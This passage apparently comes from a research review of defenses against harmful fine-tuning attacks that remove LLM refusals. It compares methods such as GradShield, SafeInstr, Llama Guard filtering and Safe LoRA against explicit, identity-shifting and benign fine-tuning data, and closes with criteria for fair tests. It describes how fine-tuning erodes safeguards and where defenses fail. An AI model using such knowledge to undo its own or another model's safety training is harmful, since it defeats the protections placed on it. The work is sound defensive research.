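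It's also unclear why averaging works. Kim and colleagues say it preserves safety knowledge from the original weights. But with their preferred $\eta$ of 0.25, the original weights make up only $0.25^{10}$ of the average after ten steps, or about a millionth. If training continues from the averaged weights, this just makes each step 25% smaller. In either case, averaging doesn't keep pulling the model back toward its original weights.

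There is better evidence that large weight changes can weaken refusal in general. In their experiments, attacks succeeded more often on models whose weights had moved further from the original. Adding random noise to the weights also removed safety before it made the model much less useful. Random noise contains no harmful requests and no persona, so refusal can apparently fail just because the weights have changed enough. However, their main measure counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it may include garbled text from a noisy model.

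Distance from the original weights doesn't explain everything, however. Penalizing it directly lowered the attack success rate only from 16.0% to 14.4% after fine-tuning on Dolly and had no effect after fine-tuning on Alpaca. It also made the models less useful. A stronger penalty might have protected refusals better, but it probably would have reduced usefulness further.

### Adding refusals or removing examples

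Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, tested several defenses on both explicitly harmful and identity-shifting data. They mixed each kind with a larger harmless summarization dataset and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mixture. They also included a weaker explicit dataset, which helps to separate the kind of attack from its strength. These are the attack success rates:

| Defense | Strong explicit data | Weak explicit data | Identity-shifting data |
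|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| Llama Guard filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Added safety examples (SafeInstr) | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

SafeInstr's results follow the strength of the attack more closely than the kind. It nearly eliminated the damage from identity-shifting data and eliminated the damage from weak explicit data, but it barely reduced the damage from strong explicit data. Another method that adds safety data had the same pattern, with attack success rates of 84% for strong explicit data and 2% and 11% for the other two attacks.

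Refusal examples can also work against strong, explicitly harmful data. In 2023, Qi and colleagues added one refusal for every harmful example in GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data and prevented about three quarters of the damage. The number and choice of safety examples may affect how well the defense works as much as the type of attack does.

The Llama Guard filter had the opposite pattern from SafeInstr because it removes training examples that look harmful, and most identity-shifting examples don't. In an audit for *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged every example in an explicitly harmful dataset but only 5% of the identity-shifting ones. The filter's weakness against identity-shifting data therefore comes from the text of the examples, not from what training on them does inside the model.

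The two moderation filters somewhat reduced the harm from identity-shifting data. Removing just a few examples may have been enough to do this, since the attack can be sensitive even to the order of its examples. The results varied a lot between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points for the Llama Guard filter and 29 for Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto directions associated with safety training. Safe LoRA did little against any of the datasets, so it offered hardly any protection that could carry over from one attack to another.

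GradShield was the only defense to nearly eliminate the damage from both strong explicit and identity-shifting data. It scores each training example by how much a small training step on it would push the model from refusing toward complying. Let $S$ be the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the answer to a harmful prompt. The score of example $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \nabla_\theta \ell(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta S$$

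where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. Training moves the weights against the gradient of $\ell$, so a positive score means that training on the example lowers $S$. GradShield removes the examples with the highest scores. This resembles the gradient filters used on ordinary harmless data, but it looks only at the competition between two opening words. Like the constraint on the first tokens, it can therefore work against attacks that lower "I" or raise "Sure" through different layers.

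GradShield also becomes less reliable when most of the data is harmful. When harmful examples made up 90% of the training data, one round of filtering left an attack success rate of 95%, and a second round lowered it to 25%. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether GradShield prevents the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data alone.

Some tests described as identity-shifting include harmful examples, which the pure form of the attack does not. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the identity-shifting prompt before each example in a dataset that contains harmful material. A defense that gives less weight to harmful examples kept the harmfulness score at 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 16.2 to 77.4 for an earlier defense. This shows that changing the prompt doesn't hide harmful examples from the defense, but not that the defense would stop an attack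 made entirely of harmless examples.

### Results by attack

The protection formula puts these results on a rough common scale. In the following table, 100% means the defense prevented all the damage, 0% means it had no effect, and a negative value means it made the damage worse. Where the original rate isn't available, the calculation treats it as zero.

| Defense and model | Explicit harmful | Identity-shifting | Benign |
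|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, Llama-2-7B | about 80% | 25% | −47% |
| First-token constraint, Llama-2-7B | 96% | 90% | 92% (summaries) |
| Weight averaging, Llama-2-7B | not tested | 100% | 83% (Dolly and Alpaca) |
| Added refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 85% | 37% (Alpaca) |
| SafeInstr, Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 89% | not tested |
| Llama Guard filter, Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 29% | not tested |
| Safe LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B | −1% | 17% | not tested |
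| GradShield, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 99% | not tested |
| RefusalGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | at least 95% | not tested | at least 83% |
| Pruning, Llama-3.1-8B | little | not tested | 88% (Dolly) |

The percentages can be compared within a row, but much less so between rows, because the models, judges and amounts of data differ. The RepNoise row omits the independent retest, in which RepNoise often failed against explicit data. RefusalGuard's numbers are based on refusals and overstate how safe its answers are. The table leaves out layer freezing because its main tests covered only explicit data, and persona vectors because nobody tested whether they restore refusals after fine-tuning on identity-shifting data.

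### Why success doesn't prove a shared route

Two attacks can take different routes and still fail against the same defense. In the earlier toy example, with $G = ah - c$, one attack lowers $a$ from 8 to 1 and another raises $c$ from 3 to 10, and both reduce the margin on harmful requests from 5 to −2. Suppose a defense halves every change to the model. The first attack then lowers $a$ to 4.5, and the second raises $c$ to 6.5. The margin is 1.5 in both cases, so the model still refuses.

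Gentler training settings resemble this defense, and weight averaging may too. The constraint on the first tokens is more selective, but any attack that changes the opening word has to overcome it, whatever its internal route. RefusalGuard is more likely to reveal a shared route because it restricts changes in one set of directions inside the model. But those directions are closely tied to the decision to refuse, so different earlier changes may all act through them.

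A defense may also work for a reason its designers didn't intend. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR, which is supposed to prevent fine-tuning from restoring knowledge about biological weapons. Much of its protection seemed to come from making the first training steps unstable, and when the researchers stabilized those steps, the knowledge returned. Such a defense could stop an attack using any data, as long as the attack's training was unstable in the same way.

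### Why failure doesn't prove different routes

Suppose a third attack raises $c$ to 18. Without a defense, the margin is −10 and the model complies, just as it does at −2, so this attack has the same success rate as the one that raises $c$ to 10. If the defense halves the change, $c$ still reaches 10.5, the margin is −2.5, and the model complies. The defense therefore fails against this attack, even though it stops the weaker one, which takes the same route.

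SafeInstr's results on weak and strong explicit data are probably a real example. Without a defense, the attack success rate is 98% for strong explicit data and 75% for identity-shifting data, which suggests that the two attacks differ in strength. The difference may be larger than these rates show, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise. Hu and colleagues also used different training settings for the two attacks.

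Two defenses with opposite results would be better evidence of separate routes. If one stopped only the explicit attack and the other stopped only the identity-shifting one, a difference in the attacks' strength couldn't explain both results. The Llama Guard filter and SafeInstr show this pattern, but the filter acts on the text before training starts, so its results don't show which changes inside the model matter. A convincing test would need two defenses that each restrict a known internal change. For example, one could protect the MLPs that seem to lose the refusal signal in Llama-2, while the other could limit movement toward a compliant persona.

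### What a fair test must hold equal

As in the internal comparisons, the attacks should be equally strong against the undefended model and well short of the maximum. In *INSEP* (2026), harmful fine-tuning left every defended version of Llama-3.2-1B within 0.07 of the undefended model's harmfulness score. The same defenses differed by up to 0.83 under an attack that removes the refusal direction. Testing only harmful fine-tuning would have made the defenses look equally ineffective.

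*A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defenses against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. A defense that only delays an attack can seem to stop it if researchers test at just one point. Suppose that, without a defense, an explicit attack breaks the model's safety after 10 steps and an identity-shifting attack breaks it after 40. A defense that makes both take four times as long raises these numbers to 40 and 160. After 50 steps, the defense seems to work only against the identity-shifting attack, though it slowed both by the same factor. Researchers should therefore compare the model's safety throughout training, with and without the defense.

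Each attack also needs its own search for effective settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 trials for every combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered a general knowledge and reasoning score by no more than 10%. The limit matters because a damaged model may comply with a harmful request without being able to give useful help. For each of the 21 models tested, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

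This is the fairest of the existing comparisons, but its nine attacks include explicitly harmful and benign fine-tuning but not the identity-shifting attack. Searching for the worst case also doesn't make the attacks equally strong. To compare routes, researchers could use the same search to find settings at which each attack removes, say, half of the undefended model's refusals, and then apply the defense.

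In a fair test, the defense must have had equal exposure to each kind of data. RepNoise failed on a new set of harmful questions, which shows how much this can matter. If a defense was trained on harmful questions from the same source as the explicit attack, it should either be trained on examples of the other attacks too or be tested on explicit data from a new source.

Finally, the tests should check that the defended model can still learn and still answers harmless requests. After fine-tuning on identity-shifting data, it should take on the persona, and after fine-tuning on harmless data, it should perform the new task. Otherwise the defense may just have blocked learning. In the *INSEP* tests, one defended model had a low harmfulness score after its refusal direction was removed, but only because it refused harmless requests too.
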